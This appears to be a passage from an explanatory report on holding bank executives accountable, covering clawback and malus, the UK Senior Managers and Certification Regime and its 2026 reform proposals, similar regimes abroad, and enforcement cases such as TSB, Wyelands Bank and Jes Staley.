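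In March 2025 the FDIC (2025) withdrew its staff's authority to publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Cooley's *FDIC Withdraws Four Biden-Era Proposed Rules* (2025) interpreted all of that day's withdrawals as a reconsideration of the previous administration's initiatives. By September, section 956 had moved from the short-term to the long-term regulatory agenda, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on an executive-pay blog. As of 2026, sixteen years after the Act, the agencies have not issued a final rule.

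### How much clawback adds to the threat

In the running example, taking back the £1m bonus from the risky project deters the executive no more than full deferral with malus did. To deter them, the bank must still be able to take more than £4m of other pay too.

Malus can hardly cancel that much under the current minimum rules, but clawback also applies to bonuses already paid. If the executive received a £1m bonus every year and the bank could recover all bonuses awarded over the previous seven years, about £7m would be at stake, including the unpaid part. A 10% chance of losing £7m costs £0.7m on average, which is more than the extra £0.5m from the risky project, so the executive would choose the safe one.

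The table gives the chance of loss above which the executive prefers the safe project, for different amounts that the bank might take.

| What the executive loses after a failure | Amount | Chance of loss that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bonus from the risky project | £1m | Above 50% |
| All unpaid bonuses, current UK minimum | £1.17m | Above 43% |
| All unpaid bonuses, UK minimum before October 2025 | £3m | Above 17% |
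| Half of all bonuses awarded over seven years | £3.5m | Above 14% |
| All bonuses awarded over seven years | £7m | Above 7% |

On paper, then, clawback more than makes up for the cut in deferral, but the executive will discount the threat. The risky project has a 10% chance of loss, so the safe project looks as good only if the executive expects to lose at least £5m of the £7m, or about 71%, if the risky one fails. An executive who expected the pay committee to recover only half would still choose the risky project. The PRA also expects adjustments to be fair, and few committees seem likely to demand seven years of bonuses over one project.

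The bank may also be unable to use the power. It has a strong case if the executive hid the 10% chance of loss. But if the executive explained the risk and the risk committee approved the project, the bank may struggle to find misbehaviour, error or a failure of risk management. Clawback therefore gives executives a good reason to disclose risks to their board, which is useful where the board would refuse the project. In the running example, though, shareholders also do better from the risky project on average, so a board that put them first might well approve it.

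### What banks have recovered

The best survey of how clawback works in practice is the Financial Stability Board's *Legal And Regulatory Challenges to the Use of Compensation Tools* (2024). The Board sent questionnaires to national authorities and held a workshop with consultants, academics and senior staff from large financial firms. Authorities ranked clawback as the hardest tool to use, while only three jurisdictions reported a high level of difficulty with malus.

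In some countries, labour law gives employers no right to reclaim pay once employees have received it. Elsewhere, a bank may need a legal opinion or a court decision on how much the employee owes, how they should repay it and how tax applies. Published cases have taken years. Banks also find it hard to prove, long after the event, how far one person caused a poor result. Courts in southern Europe are more willing to enforce clawback if the bank can connect it to guilt, but clawback is also meant to cover unintended consequences.

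Firms at the workshop broadly agreed that clawback was overrated. They said there was little evidence of its use, largely because of legal costs and the harm to a bank's reputation. The firms have some reason to play down clawback, since they would have to enforce it against their own senior people, but their account is consistent with what the authorities reported. There were exceptions. One participant's firm had won malus and clawback cases in court, and a European bank settled out of court with a former employee it had pursued after a fraud.

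Participants also warned that an employee who reports a risk incident may set off a cut in their own pay or a colleague's. If fear of clawback keeps staff quiet, the bank could learn about its risks later. Nobody at the workshop appears to have measured this effect, but it would be serious in any business where early warnings come mainly from insiders.

In the best-known recoveries, banks recovered much more by cancelling unpaid awards than by getting money repaid. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives traded by its London investment office, in what became known as the London Whale affair. The bank took back about two years' pay from each of the managers it held most responsible, both by cancelling awards they had not yet received and by demanding repayment. It said the total came to more than $100m, or roughly 2% of the loss.

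At Wells Fargo, pay taken back can be separated more clearly from pay cancelled before executives received it. In 2016 US regulators fined the bank because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up $41m in unvested shares. In April 2017 the board took back another $28m that the bank had paid him the year before. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, lost $19m in unvested shares and about $47m in share options that she had not yet exercised. Together the two lost about $135m, of which only Stumpf's $28m had already been paid. Wells Fargo put the total taken from all its executives at more than $180m.

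These sums were large, and they are good evidence that a determined board can impose real losses. Both boards acted while their banks were solvent and under intense public pressure. They could also cancel large holdings of unvested shares and unexercised options, which supports deferring pay more than clawing it back.

Silicon Valley Bank's pay committee knew about weaknesses in risk management before the bank collapsed in 2023. According to the Financial Stability Board, the committee decided not to cut executives' bonuses because it feared they would leave, since they already earned less than their counterparts at similar banks. After the collapse, the committee no longer had a functioning bank for which to recover pay.

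Members of Congress from both parties responded with bills on failed banks. FedFin's *Executive-Compensation Clawbacks* describes one that would have given the FDIC express authority to recover pay from a wide range of people connected to a bank after an ordinary failure. None of the bills became law in that Congress. In January 2025 the FDIC instead sued 17 of Silicon Valley Bank's former officers and directors for damages, which requires it to prove that they breached their duties.

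Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in March 2023 with support from the Swiss state, had rules linking pay to risk, but FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, found that excessive risk-taking and misconduct had very little effect on what people received. FINMA had pressed the bank for years to change this, with partial success, but did not take stronger legal action because it expected to lose in court.

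After the rescue, the Swiss finance ministry ordered the bank to cancel the unpaid bonuses of its executive board and to cut those of the next two levels of management by 50% and 25%. The ministry expected about 1,000 people to lose up to SFr60m in total. In 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for a group of former employees who had challenged the cuts, finding that the ministry lacked a sufficient legal basis. The ministry could appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The bank had not yet paid these bonuses, so they should have been the easiest kind to take away. The state had no power to recover bonuses already paid, and in September 2023 the Swiss government proposed a power to make a rescued bank reclaim them from the managers largely responsible.

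### Whether companies with clawback take less risk

Clawback might make executives more careful even though boards seldom use it. Most research on this covers US companies that adopted clawback voluntarily before the SEC's rule. Among companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, adoption between 2005 and 2014 was associated with lower risk-taking, judged by companies' borrowing and investment. The association was stronger at small companies and at those audited by one of the four largest accounting firms.

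The results are similar for finance. Zhang's *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior* followed 228 financial firms from 2007 to 2012. After firms adopted clawback, their return on equity and share returns became significantly less volatile. Banks and brokers accounted for most of the change.

It is not obvious why a clawback tied to accounting errors should affect investment. One explanation is that an executive who backs a risky project may later want to manipulate the accounts if it disappoints. Clawback means the executive could lose pay for doing so, which is a reason to avoid the project. This could explain some caution, but it gives no reason for an executive who would never misreport to be more cautious.

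The larger problem is that companies chose whether to adopt clawback. A board that wants to be more cautious might introduce clawback, hire a stronger risk officer and turn down risky projects in the same year. Risk would then fall after adoption even if clawback did nothing. Zhang found that firms were less likely to adopt clawback when managers and directors owned more of the shares or when more insiders sat on the board, so adopters differed from other firms.

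The Russell 3000 research tried to deal with this by pairing each adopter with a similar company that had no clawback and giving that company the same notional adoption date. Matching removes differences that appear in company data, such as size or profitability, but not a change of attitude in the boardroom. Timing is also a concern for the financial firms, because the sample begins just before the worst of the crisis, and a bank that adopted clawback in 2009 would probably have had calmer years afterwards whatever its pay policy.

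Even a real reduction in measured risk might be less beneficial than it appears. Chan and others found in 2015 that after companies voluntarily adopted clawbacks, managers manipulated accounting estimates less but cut real spending more, including spending on research. Total manipulation of earnings did not fall. A company can raise this year's profit by understating a cost or by not incurring it, but only understating it can lead to a restatement. This complicates the Russell 3000 result because that study treated research spending as a sign of risk-taking, so a manager who cut research to meet a profit target would appear more prudent.

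The same substitution could happen at a bank. An executive who wants higher profits this year can cut spending on staff who monitor risk, and the accounts will report the saving correctly. A restatement trigger makes false accounts more costly to the executive but doesn't penalize this choice. The British trigger could apply if the bank later concluded that the cuts had caused a material failure of risk management.

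Since December 2023, US rules have required nearly every listed company to have a policy, so companies no longer choose whether to adopt one, but researchers have few companies without one to use for comparison. They could compare companies that already had strict policies with those that had to introduce one, although the first group again chose to act early. This would also test only the effect of a restatement trigger, so researchers would learn little about how executives would behave if a large, honestly reported loss could cost them bonuses they had already received.

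## Making named managers answerable for named areas

Before a bank can cut or recover a bonus, it usually has to decide who was to blame, often years after the event. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which has applied to UK banks since March 2016, requires banks to record in advance who is in charge of each area. If part of the bank then breaks the rules, regulators can fine the senior manager responsible or ban them from the industry, so they can lose more than their bonus.

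### How a bank divides up responsibility

The regime starts from a list of senior management functions, which *Strengthening the link between seniority and accountability* (Allen, 2018) sets out for the Bank of England. The executive functions include chief executive, chief finance, chief risk, head of a key business area, and chief operations, which covers internal operations and technology. The list also includes some non-executives, such as the chairs of the board and of its risk, audit and pay committees, but not ordinary non-executive directors. The work a person does determines which functions they hold, whatever their job title. One person can hold several functions, but a bank must have different people as chair, chief executive and head of finance.

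Before anyone takes up one of these functions, the bank must satisfy itself that they are honest, financially sound and competent, and a regulator must approve them. The bank also gives the regulators a Statement of Responsibilities for each senior manager, which lists the activities that person answers for. A second document, the Management Responsibilities Map, describes how the managers' responsibilities fit together and how the bank is governed. Every significant part of the bank should have a senior manager responsible for it. Regulators also require every bank to assign someone certain responsibilities, such as protecting the independence of its whistleblowing arrangements.

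These rules directly counter the "Murder on the Orient Express defence". If two people share a function, each normally answers for all of it. A manager who delegates work must still oversee it. Senior managers need not be experts in everything they oversee, but they should know enough to ask questions. If a business has unusually volatile profits, for example, Allen expects its senior manager to ask the people running it why.

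Below the top level, banks themselves certify employees who could cause significant harm to the bank or its customers, including material risk takers. The bank must confirm every year that each of these employees is fit and proper. When it hires a senior manager or a certified employee, it must get references from previous employers that cover past misconduct. This is meant to stop people from hiding a bad record when they change firms.

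The last part of the regime is a set of Conduct Rules. Nearly all staff must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their area effectively, ensure it complies with regulation, and delegate only to suitable people whom they then supervise. They must tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

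### What a regulator has to prove

To act against a senior manager under the duty of responsibility in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator must prove that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so, and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The Statement of Responsibilities should make the manager's responsibility easy to prove, so a contested case is likely to depend on whether the manager took those steps.

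Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA judges whether a manager took reasonable steps by comparing them with a competent person doing the same job at the time, without hindsight. There is no fixed list of steps. The FCA considers what the manager knew or ought to have known, whether they questioned what others told them, how quickly they acted on a problem, and how well they supervised work they had delegated. A manager who did all this properly is not liable, even if the breach was serious and customers lost a lot of money.

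A regulator can also act on a breach of the Conduct Rules. In either case, it can publicly censure the manager, fine them or, if they are unfit to work in the industry, ban them.

Neither route makes a manager answerable merely because the bank lost money. A bad bet, like the risky project in the running example, does not in itself break a rule. Banks must manage their risks prudently, so a regulator might find a breach in how the bank approved the project. But if the executive explained the risk and the right committee agreed to take it, there may be little to punish, as with clawback.

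Where a regulator has a case, a ban could cost the executive far more than the bonus. As before, a failure must cost the executive more than £5m before the safe project becomes more attractive. If a ban were certain to follow a failure, one that cost the executive £1m a year would reach that figure in five years, even if the bank recovered nothing. If regulators imposed a ban after only a fifth of such failures, it would have to cost more than £25m to deter the executive. A ban would also cost someone close to retirement very little.

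### Why the government dropped the presumption

The law Parliament passed in 2013 would have put the burden of proof on the manager. Once a regulator had shown a breach in the manager's area, it could have treated the manager as guilty of misconduct unless the manager satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the government said it would replace this "presumption of responsibility" with the present duty.

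The presumption applied only to regulatory penalties, not to criminal trials, though opponents said it made bankers guilty until proven innocent. A manager who was unaware of wrongdoing would still have been liable if they had taken no reasonable steps to find out about it. A Bloomberg report, republished as Financial Tribune's *UK Banks Win Reprieve on Regulations*, leaves this out when it says bankers would have had to prove that they were unaware of wrongdoing.

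The Treasury had decided to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial services industry, which includes tens of thousands of small firms, and its main argument was that a reversed burden of proof would be disproportionate for all of them. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, called the switch a change of process rather than substance, because managers would still have to take the same steps.

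Critics did not accept this. Kay (2015), in *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability*, pointed out that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had wanted executives to be liable for wrongdoing in their area even if they had no specific knowledge of it, and that the government had at first agreed. A comment article in The Independent argued that the presumption would not have punished managers who were deliberately deceived by the occasional clever fraudster on their staff. The scandals that prompted the rule had involved large groups of people over many months, and some of them had boasted in chat rooms about what they were doing.

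Bailey was right that the standard of behaviour stayed the same, but the burden of proof matters when the evidence is thin. If nobody can establish whether a manager ever asked about a problem, the manager loses under the presumption and the regulator loses under the duty. The Commission had worried about executives who avoided finding things out, and such executives are unlikely to leave many records. The government could have kept the presumption for banks and used the milder test for everyone else, so extending the regime does not fully explain why the government dropped the presumption.

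### The crime of causing a bank to fail

A separate criminal offence, under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, came into force on the same day as the SMCR. *Strengthening accountability in banking* (Hodges and Crawford, 2016) describes it as recklessly making, or failing to prevent, a decision that leads to a bank's failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, a fine, or both.

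Prosecutors would have to prove each part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The senior manager must have taken or agreed to the decision, or failed to take steps to prevent it. They must have known at the time that it might cause the bank to fail, and their conduct must have fallen far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in their position. The decision must also have caused the bank to fail.

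This offence addresses the problem in the running example more directly than any of the pay rules. It can apply even if the bank broke no regulation, and the penalty does not depend on how much bonus is left to take. The executive in the example knows that the possible loss is far more than the bank could absorb. But a jury would still have to find that going ahead fell far below an acceptable standard, which would be difficult if the board had examined and approved the project.

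Proving what caused the failure would also be hard. A bank usually fails after many decisions by different people and then a loss of confidence among depositors, so each defendant could blame the others. The offence also does not apply if a bank nearly fails but survives without rescue, however reckless its managers were.

Nobody appears to have been charged under section 36 in the ten years since it came into force. This is weak evidence about its value, because few UK banks have failed in that time. The best known was the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, which the Bank of England sold to HSBC for £1 when its American parent failed. The possibility of prison might still make executives more careful, but a conviction would require a bank to collapse and prosecutors to trace the collapse to a particular decision.

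### The fine over TSB's computer failure

Regulators have used the less severe powers. One of the clearest cases about a manager's supervision, rather than the manager's own misbehaviour, followed the failure of TSB's computer systems in 2018. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, had bought TSB three years earlier, and TSB needed to move its customers off systems run by Lloyds, its former owner. Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, built the new platform and was going to run it.

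TSB moved its customers to a new platform over one weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the platform immediately developed faults, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers could not use its services properly. TSB did not get back to normal until that December. It paid £32.7m in compensation, and in December 2022 the PRA and the FCA fined it a total of £48.65m.

Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and an approved senior manager. He was responsible for the bank's technology, including the services SABIS supplied. TSB remained responsible for outsourced work because PRA rules required it to supervise its suppliers and manage the risks of relying on them. In April 2023 the PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB did this.

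The PRA found two main weaknesses. First, Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job as the work went on, even though the project was large and complicated and SABIS depended on many other suppliers. Second, he did not ensure that TSB got enough evidence to support SABIS's written confirmation, shortly before the move, that it was ready. Parts of this confirmation rested on what other suppliers expected to finish in time.

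This breached the Conduct Rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to make their area comply with regulation. The PRA did not ban Abarca but fined him £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he agreed to settle.

As the Commission wanted, Abarca could not escape responsibility by saying that the supplier had told him it was ready, because his job included checking. Regulators fined him for not supervising well enough, whereas they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 in 2018 for something he did himself, which was trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Global Relay's *Jeremy Hunt to overhaul UK ‘senior managers’ regime’* described Staley's fine as one of the few that regulators had issued.

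Abarca's £81,620 fine looks small as a deterrent, though. It was less than 0.2% of what the bank paid. A 10% chance of the same fine would cost the executive in the running example about £8,000 on average, against a gain of £0.5m. Damage to Abarca's reputation may have hurt him more. He appears to be the only TSB executive whom regulators fined over the failure, although he did not make the decision to go ahead alone. Because he settled, no tribunal considered whether the PRA had set the right standard for reasonable steps.

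The PRA's decision came five years after the failure. Under the current four-year minimum deferral period, a bonus awarded at the start of 2018 could have been paid in full more than a year before the decision, unless the bank had frozen it during the investigation. Regulators can still fine a manager when the bank has no unpaid bonus left to cancel.

### The changes of 2026

Ten years after the regime began, the government and regulators are cutting it back. They want to halve its burden on firms, as part of a wider effort to make the UK more attractive as a financial centre. The first changes, which the FCA (2026) and the PRA confirmed on 22 April, were fairly small. Firms got more time to apply for approval when a senior manager left unexpectedly. They also no longer had to certify the same person for overlapping roles, a change expected to cut the number of certified roles by about 15%.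 Most of the changes took effect on 24 April and the rest in July, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026).

On 22 October the regulators proposed much larger cuts in two consultation papers, the FCA's CP26/37 and the PRA's CP14/26. The table, based on National Law Review (2026), compares the current rules for banks with the proposals.

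| | Present rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, chair, and heads of finance, risk and operations | Regulator approves the appointment | No change |
| Heads of key business areas and internal audit; chairs of the risk, audit and pay committees | Regulator approves the appointment | Bank makes its own checks and notifies the regulator |
| Risk-taking staff below senior managers | Bank certifies them every year | No certification, but the bank takes reasonable steps to check their integrity |
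| References for those staff | Required | Not required under the regime |
| Statements of Responsibilities and the Responsibilities Map | Bank sends them to regulators | Bank keeps them up to date and provides them on request |
| Duty of responsibility | Applies to all senior managers | No change |

The largest change is the end of certification, which covers about 139,000 people across the financial industry. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the regime costs firms £434.5m a year and that the proposals would cut this by about 53%, or £230m. Ending certification would account for £133m of that. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) notes that the FCA has suggested calling what remains the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime", so the initials could stay the same.

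The PRA also expects the changes to cut applications for approval by about 43%, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Regulators could still require approval for a notified role in exceptional cases, such as when they had serious concerns about how the firm was run. The chief operations function, the closest to Abarca's old job, would still require approval because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents, but regulators plan to reconsider this two years after the change.

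These proposals are not yet law. The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the regulators expect to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half. Much depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would take many of the detailed requirements out of legislation and let regulators decide them. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says Parliament put the detail in law because confidence in financial regulation was low after the crisis. If the Bill passes, regulators could loosen the regime further, or tighten it again, without asking Parliament to change the law.

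Some lawyers told Law360 that letting companies simply notify the FCA of some appointments could lead to unsuitable people being appointed (*FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*). A Guardian story, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *UK to relax post-2008 rules that hold City bosses accountable for wrongdoing*, described the plans as watering down rules that the public had demanded after 2008.

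The regulators replied in a joint statement that standards of individual accountability would not change and that they remained committed to holding people to account for misconduct. Managers in notified roles would have the same duties as before, and their firms would still have to get references for them. But the regulators recognise that a lighter burden may bring more risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026).

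The regulators' reply is mostly right about what happens after a failure, since a senior manager would face the same legal test and penalties. The changes would mainly weaken checks before a failure, including checks on some people who greatly affect risk. The executive in the running example might well head a key business area, and the bank could appoint that person without approval. It could also appoint the chair of the pay committee without approval, though the chair has to decide whether to cut that executive's bonus. A trader dismissed for hiding losses could find it easier to get a similar job elsewhere if the new employer no longer had to ask for a regulatory reference.

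Keeping the responsibility documents inside the bank also has a drawback. Regulators currently receive updates when the documents change, so they can notice a gap or an unclear division of work before anything goes wrong. Under the proposals, regulators might not read some of the documents until an investigation, and the bank would have less reason to get them right early on.

The FCA also wants to abolish two catch-all functions that it thinks firms have overused, and pass their responsibilities to other senior managers. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) says firms would have more scope to show accountability through delegation and layers of management. This may be sensible for routine work, but the larger a senior manager's area, the easier it is for them to argue that they reasonably relied on a subordinate.

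### Similar rules in other countries

Several countries have adopted versions of the British regime, which differ mainly in their legal force. Australia began with a law for banks in 2018 and replaced it with the broader Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. It ties responsibility to pay more closely than the SMCR does. Firms must defer at least 40% of the variable pay of their most senior people, usually for four years, and must reduce it if those people fail in their duties. Regulators can disqualify an executive, but the government dropped a plan to fine executives for breaching these duties.

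Ireland's version is closer to the British one. Since July 2024 its largest financial firms, including banks, have had to give senior executives written responsibilities, and those executives have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. The Central Bank of Ireland can now act against an individual directly. Before the reform it first had to establish that the firm had broken the rules and that the individual had taken part.

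Hong Kong and Singapore rely more on making existing responsibilities clear. Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including risk management and information technology, but this did not create new legal liabilities. Under guidelines that took effect in September 2021, Singapore's central bank asks firms to identify senior managers and specify their responsibilities. Failing to follow the guidelines is not in itself an offence, but it can affect how the central bank supervises the firm.

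Switzerland had no such regime when Credit Suisse was rescued. The regulator, FINMA, later asked for one and for the power to fine banks. The government backed a senior managers regime in its 2024 review of the rules for large banks and included it in the reforms it set out in June 2025. Banks would have to record who is responsible for which decisions, so that FINMA could act against the people responsible and banks could cut their pay. The Swiss court's 2025 ruling on the cancelled Credit Suisse bonuses suggests that the pay powers will need a clear basis in law.

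## Whether named responsibility changed how banks are run

Most of the evidence on whether the SMCR made senior managers more careful comes from asking them, their firms and the regulators.

### What managers and firms reported

The largest survey is in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In early 2020 the PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to take part, and 120 replied. It put one set of questions to the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and another to the department that ran it. Of the 117 managers who answered the main question, 94% said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. A smaller share, 83%, reported an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, while 14% reported no change.

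The results on pay were less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents for which they had cut the variable pay of someone responsible. But the PRA could not show that the SMCR had made these cuts larger or more frequent. The pay rules were older than the regime, and firms mostly treated a manager's named responsibilities as one item among several in an annual appraisal.

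Firms also told the PRA about very little misconduct by senior managers. They must notify regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the Conduct Rules, whether by a written warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. The firms the PRA regulates had around 7,850 senior management functions between them, but in about four and a half years it received 16 such notices about senior managers, a number it thought looked modest.

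A year earlier, UK Finance, the banks' trade association, had reported on a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. According to the law firm Rahman Ravelli's *Banks Are Now Less Likely To Take Risks* (2019), UK Finance said that banks had become more cautious and that senior managers thought harder about what they were responsible for. It found less evidence that other staff had changed in similar ways.

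The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* describes interviews with 45 people at 15 banks and building societies, three years after the regime began. Senior managers could explain clearly what they were accountable for. The findings were worse for staff below them. Most firms could not show that their way of assessing certified staff worked, and many struggled to say what a breach of the Conduct Rules would look like in their own business.

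The most recent interviews are in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025). Eight years after the regime started, the two legal academics spoke to people who had put it into practice or worked under it. The interviewees agreed that record-keeping and accountability had improved, but disagreed about whether culture had. They also recalled that firms had worked intensely on the regime in 2016 and that regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere. If they are right, the surveys of 2019 and 2020 may have been done while the regime's effect was still strong.

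### Why these answers are weak evidence

The people surveyed know what changed in their own meetings and paperwork, and they largely agree about it. Their approval also deserves some weight, because banks readily complain about regulation. But their answers are much weaker evidence that banks became safer.

The PRA mostly heard from people whose job was to make the regime work. A manager who reported no change would have been criticising their own efforts, and doing so to the regulator that approves their appointment. The PRA was also assessing a policy it had helped to design. It acknowledged that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates is hard to interpret and called for some caution. UK Finance had an interest in showing that its members had reformed.

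Even a frank manager could not know how the bank would have behaved without the regime. Most firms in the FCA's stocktake had begun trying to change their culture before 2016, when the regime began, in response to past misconduct, the pay rules and ring-fencing, which makes large UK banks separate everyday banking from riskier business. The FCA did not check what interviewees said against documents.

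The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. In 2016, 58% agreed, and by 2019 the figure was 66%. This is better evidence than the 94% because employees have less reason than senior leaders to describe those leaders favourably. But the survey covered a widening group of staff over those years and had no comparison group.

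### The enforcement record

The most detailed figures on investigations come from two FCA responses to freedom of information requests, *Reference Case Number: FOI8715* and *Reference Case Number: FOI11771*. The figures cover senior managers at all kinds of financial firms, not only banks.

| FCA investigations into senior managers | March 2016 to March 2022 | January 2022 to late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
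| Opened | 71 | 24 |
| Closed | 24 | 32 |
| Closed with no formal action | 20 | 28 |
| Fine or public censure | 2 | 2 |
| Ban or loss of approval | 1 | 0 |
| Written undertaking | 1 | 0 |
| Still open at the end | 47 | 23 |

The second column omits the results of two cases in which the FCA dropped the suspected SMCR breaches partway through. Adding the columns would be misleading because the periods overlap by three months and the totals do not reconcile.

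The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) calculated that 93% of the cases closed since 2022 had ended without action. The FCA's chief executive wanted no more than a third to end that way. Of all the cases the FCA closed in 2025/26, 44% ended with no further action, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026). Timing may explain part of the gap, because the FCA was clearing out old cases in 2024. "No formal action" also includes some cases that the FCA dealt with in another way, such as through its supervisors.

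The PRA investigated 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 evaluation. The cases that had led to action by then mostly concerned breaches of the older rules.

*A View From The Exchange* (2025), by the law firm Ashurst, counted seven new FCA investigations into senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives. Ashurst suspected from the roles involved that these people worked at smaller firms.

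Few investigations have led to a penalty for poor management. In January 2024 the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, a small bank that had broken limits on large exposures and had weak risk controls. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* describes this as only the third successful action against a senior manager under the Conduct Rules, nearly eight years after they came in. It was the second based on a failure to take reasonable steps, after the TSB case. Hunter also gave an undertaking that in effect keeps him out of regulated jobs, according to Macfarlanes' *Second fine by PRA for breach of Senior Manager Conduct Rules*. MoneyAge's *Former banking non-executive director fined £72k by PRA* reported that the PRA later fined a non-executive director of Wyelands £72,000.

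Cases about honesty and disclosure have been more common, and many come from outside banking. The FCA fined the chief executive of Wise, a payments company, for not telling it about a tax penalty, according to CMS's *FCA: Final Notice: Kristo Käärmann* (2024). In August 2026 it banned two asset management executives who had helped falsify documents in an attempt to buy a bank, according to the FCA's *CEO banned for false and misleading statements*. Two months later it banned the former head of a small wealth firm for dishonestly acting as a front for a disqualified director, as Professional Adviser's *FCA bans and fines ex-CEO after misconduct led to £4m losses* (2026) reported. The table compares some of these penalties with those on bankers.

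| Person and year | Firm | What the regulator penalised | Fine | Kept out of the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, 2018 | Barclays | Trying to identify a whistleblower | £642,000 | No |
| Carlos Abarca, 2023 | TSB | Poor supervision of a supplier | £81,620 | No |
| Iain Hunter, 2024 | Wyelands Bank | Not taking reasonable steps in running the bank | £118,808 | Yes, by undertaking |
| Kristo Käärmann, 2024 | Wise | Not disclosing a tax penalty | £350,000 | No |
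| Jes Staley, 2025 | Barclays | Misleading the FCA | £1.1m | Barred from senior roles |
| Paul Taylor, 2026 | Blue Horizon | Falsifying documents | £489,000 | Yes |
| Jeffrey Dawkins, 2026 | Vector Wealth | Acting as a front | Almost £270,000 | Yes |

The two smallest fines in the table, Abarca's and Hunter's, are the only ones for how a manager ran part of a bank. They are the better guide to what a reckless but honest executive could expect, because excessive risk-taking is usually a failure of management rather than a lie to the regulator. These fines may be smaller because regulators have reasons to treat lying as worse than poor supervision, and because Abarca and Hunter probably earned much less than Staley.

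The FCA recently decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the financial firm BancTrust, £99,600 for disclosure failings that it considers negligent. Mondaq's *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings* explains that the FCA rated the failings at level 2 on a five-point scale, which set the fine at 10% of his relevant income. Fines calculated this way start from the manager's pay rather than from other people's losses. The decision is provisional because Fuenmayor has challenged it in the Upper Tribunal.

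### Staley's two cases

Staley's first case also cost him £500,000 of his bonus, according to Rahman Ravelli. But Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, considered the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of Staley's yearly pay.

In the second case, Staley approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA claiming that he and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were not close. The FCA fined him £1.8m and banned him from senior roles in the industry, and he challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal. In June 2025 the tribunal found that he had known the letter was inaccurate and had recklessly misled the regulator. He did not seek permission to appeal in time, and the FCA made the decision final in July, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

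Staley broke three rules, which require integrity, openness with regulators and proper disclosure (Fountain Court Chambers, *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases*, 2025). None of them concerns how a bank manages risk, so the best-known penalties under a regime that grew out of the financial crisis are for conduct unrelated to losing a bank's money.

The tribunal did cut Staley's fine by 40%, to £1.1m, because Barclays had not let him receive deferred shares (The Irish Times, *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links*, 2025). LexisNexis' *UK Upper Tribunal upholds FCA findings against ex-Barclays CEO Staley* (2025) puts the amount he had to forgo after leaving the bank at £17.8m, about 16 times the final fine. As at Wells Fargo, most of what the executive lost was money the bank had not yet handed over. The reduction also means that these penalties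 do not simply add up, since a manager who has already lost deferred pay may get a smaller fine.

### Whether few penalties mean the rules work

Hickman considers two explanations for so few penalties. The regime may have stopped managers from misbehaving, or regulators may have failed to enforce it. She leans towards poor enforcement. In an earlier article, *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022), she concluded that "irresolute application" and inconsistent messages were holding the regime back.

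The FCA opened 71 investigations into senior managers in six years. It has pointed out that this is few for a regime that covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions from the start and about 48,000 other firms from December 2019. A low number would be expected if the rules had prevented nearly all misconduct, but the number opened each year rose from two in 2016 to about 15 by 2019, so suspected breaches did not disappear.

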